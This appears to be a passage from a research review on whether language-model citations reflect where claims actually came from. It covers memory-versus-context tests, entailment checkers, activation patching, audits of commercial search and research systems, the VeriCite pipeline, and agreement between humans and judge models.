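| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
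| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest ones. The model family matters at least as much, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model of similar size. Nobody has shown that the trend continues beyond 14 billion parameters. The test needs only the model's answers, so researchers could also run it on commercial models.

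The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from context. The two smallest models cited passages for far fewer claims of either kind. When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen 7B answered 1037 and cited two passages in which the researchers had changed the date to 1866. A reader can't tell from a citation whether the model used the passage.

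The test covers only the value the researchers changed. In another example, Qwen 7B was asked to name an actor. It answered Jerry Reed and correctly dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977, although the year in the passages was 1952. The year probably came from the model's memory, but the name may have come from the passages.

### How the size of the edit affects the result

The rates also depend on how false the new value is. Abbas and colleagues tried three distances for dates:

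| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | Qwen2.5 14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The test penalizes a model for rejecting an absurd date, even though rejecting it is reasonable. Qwen 7B stated that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967 because the edited passages gave that date, and the test counts this as a success. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, which shows where a claim came from only if the false value is believable. The smallest edits are therefore the most informative. They also resemble real corrections, which usually change a figure only slightly.

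Some answers don't fit either category. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen 14B gave the false value but also mentioned the true one and flagged the passages as possibly wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the planted year, 2029, and warned that this might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from context. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. For a user, this is arguably the best response to an altered source, because it reports the passage's content and warns that it may be wrong.

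Small mistakes in the edits can matter even more. At first, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original year in a heading and appear to have remembered it. Fixing this and excluding questions that contained the value lowered Qwen 7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The range of 1.2% to 15.7% therefore applies to these models under one setup.

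These figures don't contradict the 12% to 57% from the first planting study, because the two tests measure different things. A model can take a fact from a passage and then attach the wrong label to it. The planting test might detect that error, but value substitution would not.

### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment check could show if a claim came from the model's memory or from the context. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen context claim gets a higher support score than a randomly chosen memory claim. A perfect check would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

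The main checker compared each claim with all the passages and kept the highest score. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better. When the main checker used only the cited passage for Qwen 7B, its AUROC was 0.532, with a confidence interval of 0.415 to 0.646.

The researchers' explanation for this failure can't account for their own results. They call the failure structural because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support finds no mismatch. But they had removed the true value from every passage. On Qwen 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 memory cases, compared with 96.5% of the cited context claims. In the Seljuk example, the passages gave 1866 and the model answered 1037, so a competent check should have found a contradiction.

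A simple text search that flagged every claim whose value was missing from the cited passage would have caught all 35 memory claims and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 373 cited context claims. It wouldn't do as well on claims without numbers or with different wording, but it shows that the cited passages contained enough information for a checker to catch the memory claims.

The checker also gave low support scores to claims that did match their passages, averaging 0.214 for context claims and 0.329 for memory claims. If it scored claims this low even when the passage contained the right value, its failure on memory claims is stronger evidence of a flaw in this checker than of a limit on checking in general. Testing four checkers makes it less likely that one poor choice explains the result, but all four could have the same weakness.

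The structural argument does apply to a case this experiment leaves out, in which the journal article is unedited and the model produces the 9 mmHg figure from memory, then cites the article. The passage supports the claim, so even a perfect entailment check would correctly pass the citation.

A better verifier might therefore catch claims from memory that contradict their cited passages, but not a citation like this one, where the passage supports the claim. The contradicted claims are also the most likely to mislead a reader.

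### Knowing a fact and using a passage

Abbas and colleagues looked for signs of use in the model's probabilities instead. One of the signals they tested compares how probable the claimed value v is with and without the passages:

change = log p(v | question, passages) − log p(v | question)

If the model gives "9" a probability of 2% before it sees the passages and 95% afterwards, the passages probably supplied the number. If the probability was already 90% beforehand, they added little.

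Signals of this kind had an average AUROC of about 0.79 across the six models when measured at the exact token in dispute, and about 0.70 or less when measured over the whole sentence. Probabilities taken only with the passages present were almost useless, because the model then assigns the value a high probability wherever it came from.

But Qwen 7B usually followed the passages even when it could answer from memory. It could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When given the edited passages, it followed them for 191 of these claims and gave the value from memory for only 29. Among these 220 claims, the signal's AUROC fell to 0.651.

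The signal is too weak to act on. If missing a claim the model made from memory is as bad as raising a false alarm, flagging helps only if more than half the flags are right, and no more than 45% were right for any model. Developers could justify flagging if they considered a missed claim several times worse than a false alarm, but most of the flags would still be wrong.

Wallat and colleagues suggest adding "model memory" as a source that the model can cite. In a restricted system, the developer would only have to add one label to the list, and the model would then have a valid label for claims that no passage supports. But the model would have to label its use of memory correctly, and none of these experiments shows that it can.

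### Removing documents one at a time

Another approach is to take away a document and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built this into a system for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The system retrieves ten documents, removes one, has the model answer again, and scores the document's influence:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

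In the worked example, the model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. The result is less striking because the system sets the threshold near the median score, so about half the documents normally count as influential whatever their scores. Changes in the answer's wording also raise the score, even when its meaning stays the same.

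Faizan and Alharthi didn't use the removal test in their full run of 7,405 questions because it requires about eleven answers per question instead of one. The paper therefore doesn't show how often cited documents have no influence on the answer.

Removing a document to test its influence can also miss that influence. If a model takes the 9 mmHg figure from the journal article and someone removes the article, the model can still find the figure in the regulator's summary and give the same answer. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, removing passages one at a time only weakly distinguished claims based on the model's memory from those based on its context, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67.

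The model may also remember the document. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) compared how often answers from six systems hedged when the supplied papers included a closely related one and when that paper was replaced with another. Replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 percentage points if the model didn't remember it, but by only 14 points if it did. Some answers named the missing paper. Restricting citations could keep such a paper out of the citation labels, but couldn't stop it from influencing the text.

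### Inside the decision to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it attach a citation. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Patching means copying some of these activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.

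They ran each question twice. In one run, the model received a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it received an unrelated fact in the same sentence form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which would start a citation, over a full stop, which would end the sentence. They scored each patch as follows:

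score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference. If the strength is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −1 after patching, the score is 3/8, so the patch restored 37.5% of the difference.

The patches show where the name matching described earlier takes place. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was identical in both runs, but changing the activations at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks the name there if it has already appeared in the document. Many later parts of the model contribute to the decision. Disrupting some of them individually removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, but no single part could restore it.

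This fits the planting studies, in which a few matching words were enough to produce a citation. But matching the name was also a good way to pick out the relevant documents in this experiment, because they contained the name and the irrelevant ones apparently didn't. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The researchers also suggest that the process that triggers a citation may be separate from the one that produces the answer, but acknowledge that they didn't trace the latter.

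They then tried to correct citation errors by weakening or strengthening the parts they had identified. Reducing some parts to 60% of their original strength suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations (citations to irrelevant documents), with a small loss of factual accuracy. With only 13 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 87%. Strengthening other parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations.

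On the full set of questions, however, stronger settings produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and weaker settings produced fewer of both. The adjustment changes how readily the model cites, but it doesn't selectively remove spurious citations.

The main experiment also tests only whether the model cites a single document. In most restricted systems, the model must choose among many passages, and that choice may work differently. When van Dort and Heuss applied the same adjustments to 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents each, the share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some answers named the right document in the wrong format, so the true figures may be higher, but the adjustments didn't solve the problem of choosing the right documents.

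## Audits of deployed search and research systems

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a fixed set of passages. In an audit, researchers let a system do its own searching, then open the pages it cites and check whether they support the answer. This is closer to what users get, but auditors often can't see how the system produced its citations. A working link doesn't show that the system restricted its citations, because an unrestricted model can also write correct links.

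### How the audited systems cite

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent with web search and ran 14 models in it. The models wrote their reports in Markdown, a plain-text format, and typed out the links themselves. A prompt set the citation format, but the paper describes no mechanism that restricted the models to citing web addresses they had retrieved.

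In *OpenBioRQ*, three open-weight models used ten biomedical search tools and cited journal articles and clinical trials by ID number. Some of these ID numbers didn't exist, so the models can't have been restricted to citing records they had found. Both studies tested real models in software the researchers wrote, rather than in finished products.

*Verified Misguidance* tested conditions closer to deployment, sending 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity through each company's own web search. The results are published as the CiteTrace dataset. The citation formats were similar to those described in the section on commercial interfaces. The study doesn't establish whether any of the companies limits its models' citations to the search results.

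Two other audits tested products as customers saw them. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited public search engines and research agents such as Perplexity and Copilot. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford, tested research tools for lawyers. In both cases, readers can't tell from the finished answers what the software allowed the model to cite.

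| Audit | Form of the citation | Restricted to retrieved sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | a link the model types | none described |
| *OpenBioRQ* | an article or trial number the model types | no |
| *Verified Misguidance*, Anthropic | an address and a text field | unknown |
| *Verified Misguidance*, other companies | an address tied to part of the answer | unknown |
| *DeepTRACE* | a link in the finished answer | unknown |
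| *Hallucination-Free?* | a link to a legal document | unknown |

### Working links without the stated fact

Onweller and colleagues drew 130 research questions from two existing collections and gave each citation three separate scores. "Link Works" is 1 if the address returns readable content. "Relevant Content" is 1 if a judge model decides that the page covers the same topic as the claim. "Fact Check" is 1 if a judge model finds the claim's facts, numbers and dates supported by the page. A selection of the results:

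| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, although the paper doesn't describe restricting the model to retrieved addresses. Such a restriction could have prevented at most one failed link. More than half of the model's citations still failed the fact check.

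The paper's results probably come from fewer questions than it suggests. It also reports how often each model produced a cited report at all, and success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 questions, though they fit 30. With 30 questions, Pixtral Large's 16.7% would mean five reports, too few to say much about that model.

*OpenBioRQ* also found that citations were more likely to be unsupportive than nonexistent. Of 4,863 article and trial numbers, about 35 (0.7%) didn't exist. The first count of missing records was more than ten times too high because the software mistook temporary refusals by the databases for missing records. Of the 4,649 real citations that a judge model then assessed, 15.9% didn't support their claims.

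In one of them, a model wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine had remained at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the article number it gave belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 3,342 of the real citations, 13.1% of which failed. The rate was 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 citations. The unweighted average of the three rates is 30%.

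The gap was much wider in reference answers that a language model wrote for the benchmark. Nearly all the article numbers in these answers were real, but in a sample of about 360, the judge model rated roughly 74% as not supporting the claims. A second judge model gave almost the same rate on a smaller sample. *OpenBioRQ* therefore doesn't use these citations as an answer key. Other benchmarks that rely on model-written reference answers may have the same problem undetected.

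LexisNexis had advertised the linked citations in its legal research tool as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the tool. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. In one case, a Thomson Reuters tool attributed a statement to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that isn't in those rules.

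The rules are real, so a link to them would work. The 17% to 33% figure includes other kinds of false answers, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations. The products have changed since 2024.

### What the judges count as failure

The judge used by Onweller and colleagues gives a claim a 0 if the cited page contradicts it, if the page doesn't contain it, or if the judge is uncertain. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so its scores don't show what share of facts the models got wrong. For GPT-5.4, the 52.3% that failed could be mostly contradictions or mostly claims the judge couldn't settle, which differ greatly in seriousness.

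The software also cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before the judge assessed its relevance. The paper doesn't report whether the fact-checking judge saw the full page. If it saw the same short extract, the cut accounts for some of the gap between relevance and support. In the blood-pressure example, the opening of the journal article names the drug and the trial, so the page would be judged relevant. The 9 mmHg result might come 20,000 characters later, and a fact-checking judge that saw only the extract would count it as missing.

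The results also depend on how the software pairs claims with citations. If a citation follows several sentences without one, the software assigns it to all of them, so a model that opens a paragraph with its own general remark and cites a source at the end can fail on the remark. The software also tests each source separately. If a sentence combines the 9 mmHg figure from one source with a safety finding from another, neither source supports the whole sentence, and both citations can fail. ALCE's recall score avoids this by joining the cited passages before checking them.

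The study's ranking of models is still better evidence than its percentages. All 14 models faced the same rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5 Mini. But the researchers say only that they adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, and they don't report how often it agreed with people. The ranking may also partly reflect where each model tends to put its citations.

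*OpenBioRQ* is more lenient. Its judge model rated whether a source supported a claim fully, partly or not at all, and the 15.9% includes only the last group. Another 46.7% gave partial support, and 37.4% gave full support. In a trial, a stricter reading of 25 partial cases moved ten of them to "no support".

The judge was also given only titles and abstracts, which often leave out the detail a claim needs. In a test on 149 citations where a judge had the full text, the failure rate was 16.1%. The missing text therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures, though the sample is small.

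The choice of judge makes a larger difference. The main judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under test. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the citations, the failure rate was 10.6%. In a preliminary check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the judge models did, and they agreed with the judge models much less than those models agreed with each other. No medical experts have checked the results yet, and *OpenBioRQ* describes its rate as an estimate that depends on the judge.

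*Verified Misguidance* uses five labels instead:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | the page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | the claim is stronger or broader than the page | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | the page states the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | the page has related content, in a different context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | the page doesn't contain the main claim | 24.5% |

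"Fabricated" here describes the claim rather than the source, since the researchers had fetched every one of these pages. The study's headline failure rate of 30.6% counts only the last two labels. A citation therefore passes even if the page reports that a drug raised blood pressure and the answer says the drug lowered it. The researchers pass such citations because the page at least contains the claim in some form. But the page does not support the claim, and neither does a page whose finding the model has exaggerated. Under this report's definition of support, the failure rate is 38.8%.

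### A wrong label or no evidence at all

Like Buchmann and Gurevych, *DeepTRACE* separates claims with a poorly chosen citation from claims that no available source supports. It breaks an answer into statements and compares each one with every source the system lists. One table records which sources the answer cites for a statement, and another records which sources support it. Two of its scores follow from the tables:

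citation accuracy = links that are cited and supporting / all cited links

citation thoroughness = links that are cited and supporting / all supporting links

Suppose a system lists the journal article, the registry entry and the regulator's summary, and cites the article and the registry entry for the 9 mmHg figure. One of the two cited sources supports the figure, so accuracy is 50%. The article and the summary both support it, but the system cites only one of them, so thoroughness is also 50%. If the system had cited the registry entry alone, both scores would be zero, even though two sources in its list support the answer. A developer could fix that error by changing the citation to the article or the summary.

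On 303 questions, citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across the products. Research modes, which search for longer, could be very thorough, but many of their statements had no support in any listed source, so better citation labels alone wouldn't fix those answers.

### More searching and less support

One might expect a model that searches longer to support its claims better. Onweller and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

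| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, but support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). The paper describes this average fall as about 42%, which should be percentage points.

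Most of GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% happens between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with only a modest decline in between. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit, but some of the samples seem to be small. Claude's results at ten calls (92.3% working links and 74.4% support) are consistent with 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. With samples of that size, chance could account for a good part of Claude's decline, but GPT-5.4's fall is too large for that.

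Onweller and colleagues explain the decline as information overload, in which the model finds good pages but mixes up their facts as the number of sources grows. This is plausible and fits the relevance scores, but more searching also changes what the model writes. A report based on two searches may contain a few broad claims that appear near the top of any page on the subject. After 100 searches, the model can include detailed claims that combine several pages, and these are more likely to fail under the scoring rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give a model more pages while keeping the claims it has to support the same.

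The limit is also a maximum, so a model may stop earlier. A lower share of supported claims doesn't mean fewer of them, since a longer report can contain more supported facts and many more unsupported ones. Someone who plans to check every citation might accept the longer report, but someone who trusts the links would be worse off with it.

A restriction on citations wouldn't stop the decline in support, since each additional search adds real pages that the model is allowed to cite.

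### Claude Haiku against GPT-5

*Verified Misguidance* contains the largest comparison between companies. Its questions are titles of posts from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. The ten models wrote 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. The researchers removed pages that the software couldn't fetch and claims that the judge couldn't assess, which left 761,495 citations.

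On the fidelity test, 12.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations failed, compared with 42.3% of GPT-5's. The study can't show that this difference comes from Anthropic's interface, which, unlike OpenAI's web search, can return exact source text with each citation.

Differences in the prompt don't explain the gap, because all ten models received the same short instruction, which didn't mention a citation format. According to the appendix, they also had the same output length limit and the same collection period, from March 26 to April 9, 2026. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the API allowed it, which excluded the GPT-5 models.

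The search tools were different, though, and returned different pages. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and only 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Haiku, the shares were 12.8% and 31.8%. Official documents are often longer than blog posts and may be harder to summarize. The software kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so a fact near the end of a long report would look fabricated. It also failed to read PDFs, which removed about 120,000 citations from the test.

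How the study extracted claims may matter even more. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the study took the last two sentences before each citation marker. The first of these sentences may be unrelated to the source, and the judge may treat it as the main claim. For Google, the study used the part of the answer that the interface links to a source.

For Anthropic, the appendix lists the cited_text field as the text to be judged, and the study treats it as part of the model's answer. But in Anthropic's document interface, cited_text contains words copied from the source. If the same is true of its web search, the judge compared a quotation from the page with the page itself. Nearly all such quotations should pass, whatever Claude wrote next to them. The remaining 12% could come from pages that had changed or that the software had extracted badly. This is an inference from the field's name and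 needs to be checked against the data. Until then, Haiku's 12.3% is weak evidence of how well its citations support its claims.

The test by Onweller and colleagues offers a partial check, because five of the same models appear in it and all of them typed their own links:

| Model | Failed with typed links (Onweller and colleagues) | Failed with company interface (*Verified Misguidance*) |
|---|---|---|
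| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.8% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.1% | 44.9% |

Haiku's lead over GPT-5 Mini is 30 points in one test and 32.5 in the other, though the absolute rates in the two columns aren't comparable because the questions, judges and definitions of failure differ. If Anthropic's interface were the main reason for the lead, it should have been much smaller when neither model used its company's citation format. Haiku may stay closer to its sources. It may also place its citations in a way that suits both tests, because both can treat a citation as covering sentences that come before it.

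Failure rates also differed between two Perplexity models that return citations in the same format. Sonar's citations failed 34.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for Sonar Reasoning Pro, which reasons before it answers and cites about half as often. At xAI, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had a slightly higher failure rate than the ordinary version (42.6% against 40.5%). Support can therefore vary a great deal without any change to the citation format, and reasoning doesn't reliably improve it.

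*Verified Misguidance* attributes 88% of the variance in fidelity to the company that provides the model, but this figure covers only the differences between the models' averages. According to the study's own figures, those differences make up only about 8% of the total variation in fidelity scores, and the rest is variation among the citations of each model. The extraction method also varied by company, so the 88% includes its effects, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the search from that of the model. The 88% is therefore not strong evidence that search systems or interfaces determine fidelity.

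The two studies disagree about whether citing less is better. Onweller and colleagues argue that factual support is lower for companies whose models cite more. In *Verified Misguidance*, the failure rate was lower in answers with more than 20 citations (28.2%) than in answers with one to five (33.7%). Neither result shows what would happen if a given model cited more or less, because models that cite more also differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet, for example, gives many citations per answer and has a low measured failure rate.

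A fairer test of the interfaces would give one model the same questions and retrieved pages each time and change only the citation format. Researchers would then use the same method for every format to compare the model's own sentences with the cited pages.

### From one citation to a whole answer

Answers usually have several citations, so the share of answers with at least one bad citation is higher than the share of citations that are bad. In *Verified Misguidance*, Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same failure rate per citation, but 35.6% of Haiku's answers and 62.9% of Sonnet's contained at least one failure. Sonnet's answers averaged 12.7 citations that the researchers could assess, compared with 5.3 for Haiku's. For the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, 91.8% of answers contained at least one failure.

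The higher figure in the paper's abstract, up to 96%, is a share of answers, although the abstract describes it as the share of users who encounter a misleading citation. It also includes two other kinds of failure. One is a source whose purpose doesn't fit the question, such as an advertisement cited for a plain fact. The other is a type of source that the researchers consider unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

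Suitability is a separate problem from fidelity, because a blog can contain exactly the words a model attributes to it and still be a poor basis for a medical decision. Of all citations, 27.1% failed the suitability test. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, at 8.0%, compared with 30.1% for Haiku, although Haiku did better than GPT-5 on fidelity. The suitability score depends only on the subject and the type of source, so it can penalize a careful blog post by a doctor and pass an outdated official page.

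Dead links were also more common than one might expect from systems that return structured citations. The share of citations leading to pages that were no longer accessible ranged from 2.1% to 15.5% across models, and exceeded 14% for both Google models. The researchers attribute this to pages and sites that had gone offline, like the climate assessment mentioned earlier.

All ten models in the study reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so comparing their answers alone would not have revealed how much their citations differed. The Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed the fidelity test, although the doubt about what that test measured for Claude applies here too. The models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

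## Whether added checks and readers catch unsupported citations

If a cited page exists but doesn't support the claim, either the system has to detect the mismatch before it shows the answer, or the reader has to notice it afterwards. To detect it, the system needs a second check after it validates the pointer.

The second stage splits the answer into claims and checks whether the cited text supports each one. If a claim fails, the stage can revise it to fit the source, replace the citation, delete the claim, or abstain from answering.

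### Five claims in one sentence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a series of tests of search systems called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In TREC's RAG track, systems answer questions and cite passages from a fixed collection. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example, an answer about how Taylor Swift's age affected her relationships. One sentence says that the age difference and John Mayer's reputation as a playboy strained her relationship with Mayer, who was 11 years older, and that she felt taken advantage of.

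The first passage it cites is a timeline of her relationships. A magazine article in the same collection, which the paper quotes in another example, covers the same romance. Going by the text the paper quotes, the two sources support these parts of the sentence:

| Claim | Timeline (cited) | Magazine article |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer was 11 years older | yes | yes |
| He had a reputation as a playboy | yes | no |
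| The age difference strained the relationship | no | yes |
| His reputation strained the relationship | no | no |
| Swift felt taken advantage of | no | yes |

A human assessor and GPT-4o both rated the timeline as partial support. A check that can only pass or fail the whole sentence would have to accept three claims that the timeline doesn't support or reject two that it does. If the system checked each claim separately, it could keep the timeline for the first two, cite the magazine for the third and fifth, and delete the fourth. It would also have to read the other two passages the sentence cites, since they may support some of the claims that the timeline doesn't.

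The check also needs the right amount of source text. citeformer's *ADR-013* (2026), a design note, points out that the library compares a claim with the entire source, so an unrelated part of a long document can produce a false match. It proposes comparing the claim with only the exact cited span, but leaves this for a later version and gives no measurements. However, a span can be too short, as with the earlier quotation that left out "We found no evidence that". Comparing the claim with the span and the sentences around it would be safer.

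### VeriCite's three stages

*VeriCite* builds a support check into the writing of the answer. It uses TRUE, the entailment model from ALCE, and works in three stages:

1. The model answers the question from five passages and adds citations. TRUE compares each statement with its cited passages, joined together, and the system deletes every statement that doesn't follow from them.
2. The model looks at each passage separately and decides whether it helps to answer the question. If so, the model writes an answer from that passage alone. TRUE checks each statement again, and software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
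3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removes repetition and merges the citations. Its instructions tell it not to change their meaning.

In the third stage, the model receives the original passages again, and nothing checks the text it produces. It could therefore add a detail or merge two statements into one that neither source supports.

The researchers tested five open-weight models on 2,948 questions from ASQA, ELI5, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a set of questions that usually take two to four steps of reasoning. They compared VeriCite with ordinary prompting, two kinds of prompting with shortened passages, and APO, which trains the model to prefer well-attributed sentences. The table leaves out the shortened passages, which never had the best overall score. Citation F1 combines citation recall and precision:

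| Model | Citation F1: prompting | VeriCite | APO | Correctness: prompting | VeriCite | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 40.2 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 38.9 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.3 |

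VeriCite raised citation F1 by 6 to 12 points over prompting, but changed correctness by less than one point in either direction. APO scored higher on correctness with Llama 3 and Gemma 2, contrary to the paper's conclusion that VeriCite matches or exceeds the best alternative.

The effect on correctness also differed between datasets, which the averages don't show. With VeriCite, all five models scored higher than with prompting on ASQA's factual questions, but 1.4 to 2.2 points lower on ELI5's "how" and "why" questions, where starting scores were only 11 to 16. Explanations often put several facts in one sentence, so deleting every sentence that isn't fully supported may remove useful content along with the errors.

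### What the check contributes

The researchers also removed parts of VeriCite one at a time, using Llama 3 on ASQA:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| Full VeriCite | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the entailment check | 41.6 | 68.9 |
| Without the first answer | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the separate reading of passages | 38.6 | 75.4 |

Without the check, the answers were just as correct, but the citations were no better than with prompting. So on this dataset, the check improved the citations, and combining two sets of statements improved the answers.

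VeriCite's citation gain is probably somewhat inflated. It uses ALCE's citation metrics, so TRUE seems to have both filtered the statements and graded the result. Using TRUE for both inflated scores in ALCE's own experiments.

The same caution applies to a comparison of checkers on 200 ASQA questions. Citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama 3 checked its own statements. TRUE was probably also the grader, which may have raised its score. But DeepSeek-R1 almost matched it without that advantage, so Llama 3's lower score is a reason not to let a small model check its own work.

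The paper gives no running times, but its procedure implies 7 to 12 model calls for five passages instead of one, plus an entailment check for every statement. The model writes a first answer, decides separately whether each passage is useful, writes up to five more answers and then combines the results. Some of this work can run at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

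### How often people and judge models agree

How well a support check works depends on its judge, and the largest comparison here between model and human judges comes from TREC. In 2024, NIST's assessors made 10,907 judgments on the answers 45 systems gave to 36 questions. They read each sentence alongside the first passage it cited and rated the support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o judged the same pairs.

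For 6,742 of the pairs, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdict. Thakur and colleagues report that the two agreed 56% of the time. Their figures and totals give the following breakdown, in percent of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Assessor: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

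The assessors found no support in 34.7% of the pairs, although every cited passage existed in the collection. GPT-4o found at least some support in about 60% of the pairs that the assessors rejected, but it rejected under 4% of the pairs they rated as fully supported.

These figures count every disagreement as GPT-4o's error, though the human assessor may have been wrong. Another person reassessed 537 disagreements from across the study. Where the assessor hadn't seen GPT-4o's verdict, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that judge models can be a reliable alternative to people. But this evidence comes only from disputed cases and from one extra judge, who rejected GPT-4o's verdict about half the time.

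People and models also make different mistakes. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also rated passages as partial support when they only shared the sentence's theme. Human assessors overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed it. One assessor decided that the cited passage fully supported a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles, but GPT-4o and the researchers judged that it didn't.

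Adding a second judge model may not help much. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, so two models can easily make the same mistake. Showing assessors the model's verdict raised their agreement with it to 72% on another 4,165 pairs. Some of that increase may come from assessors correcting their own oversights, and some from deferring to the model.

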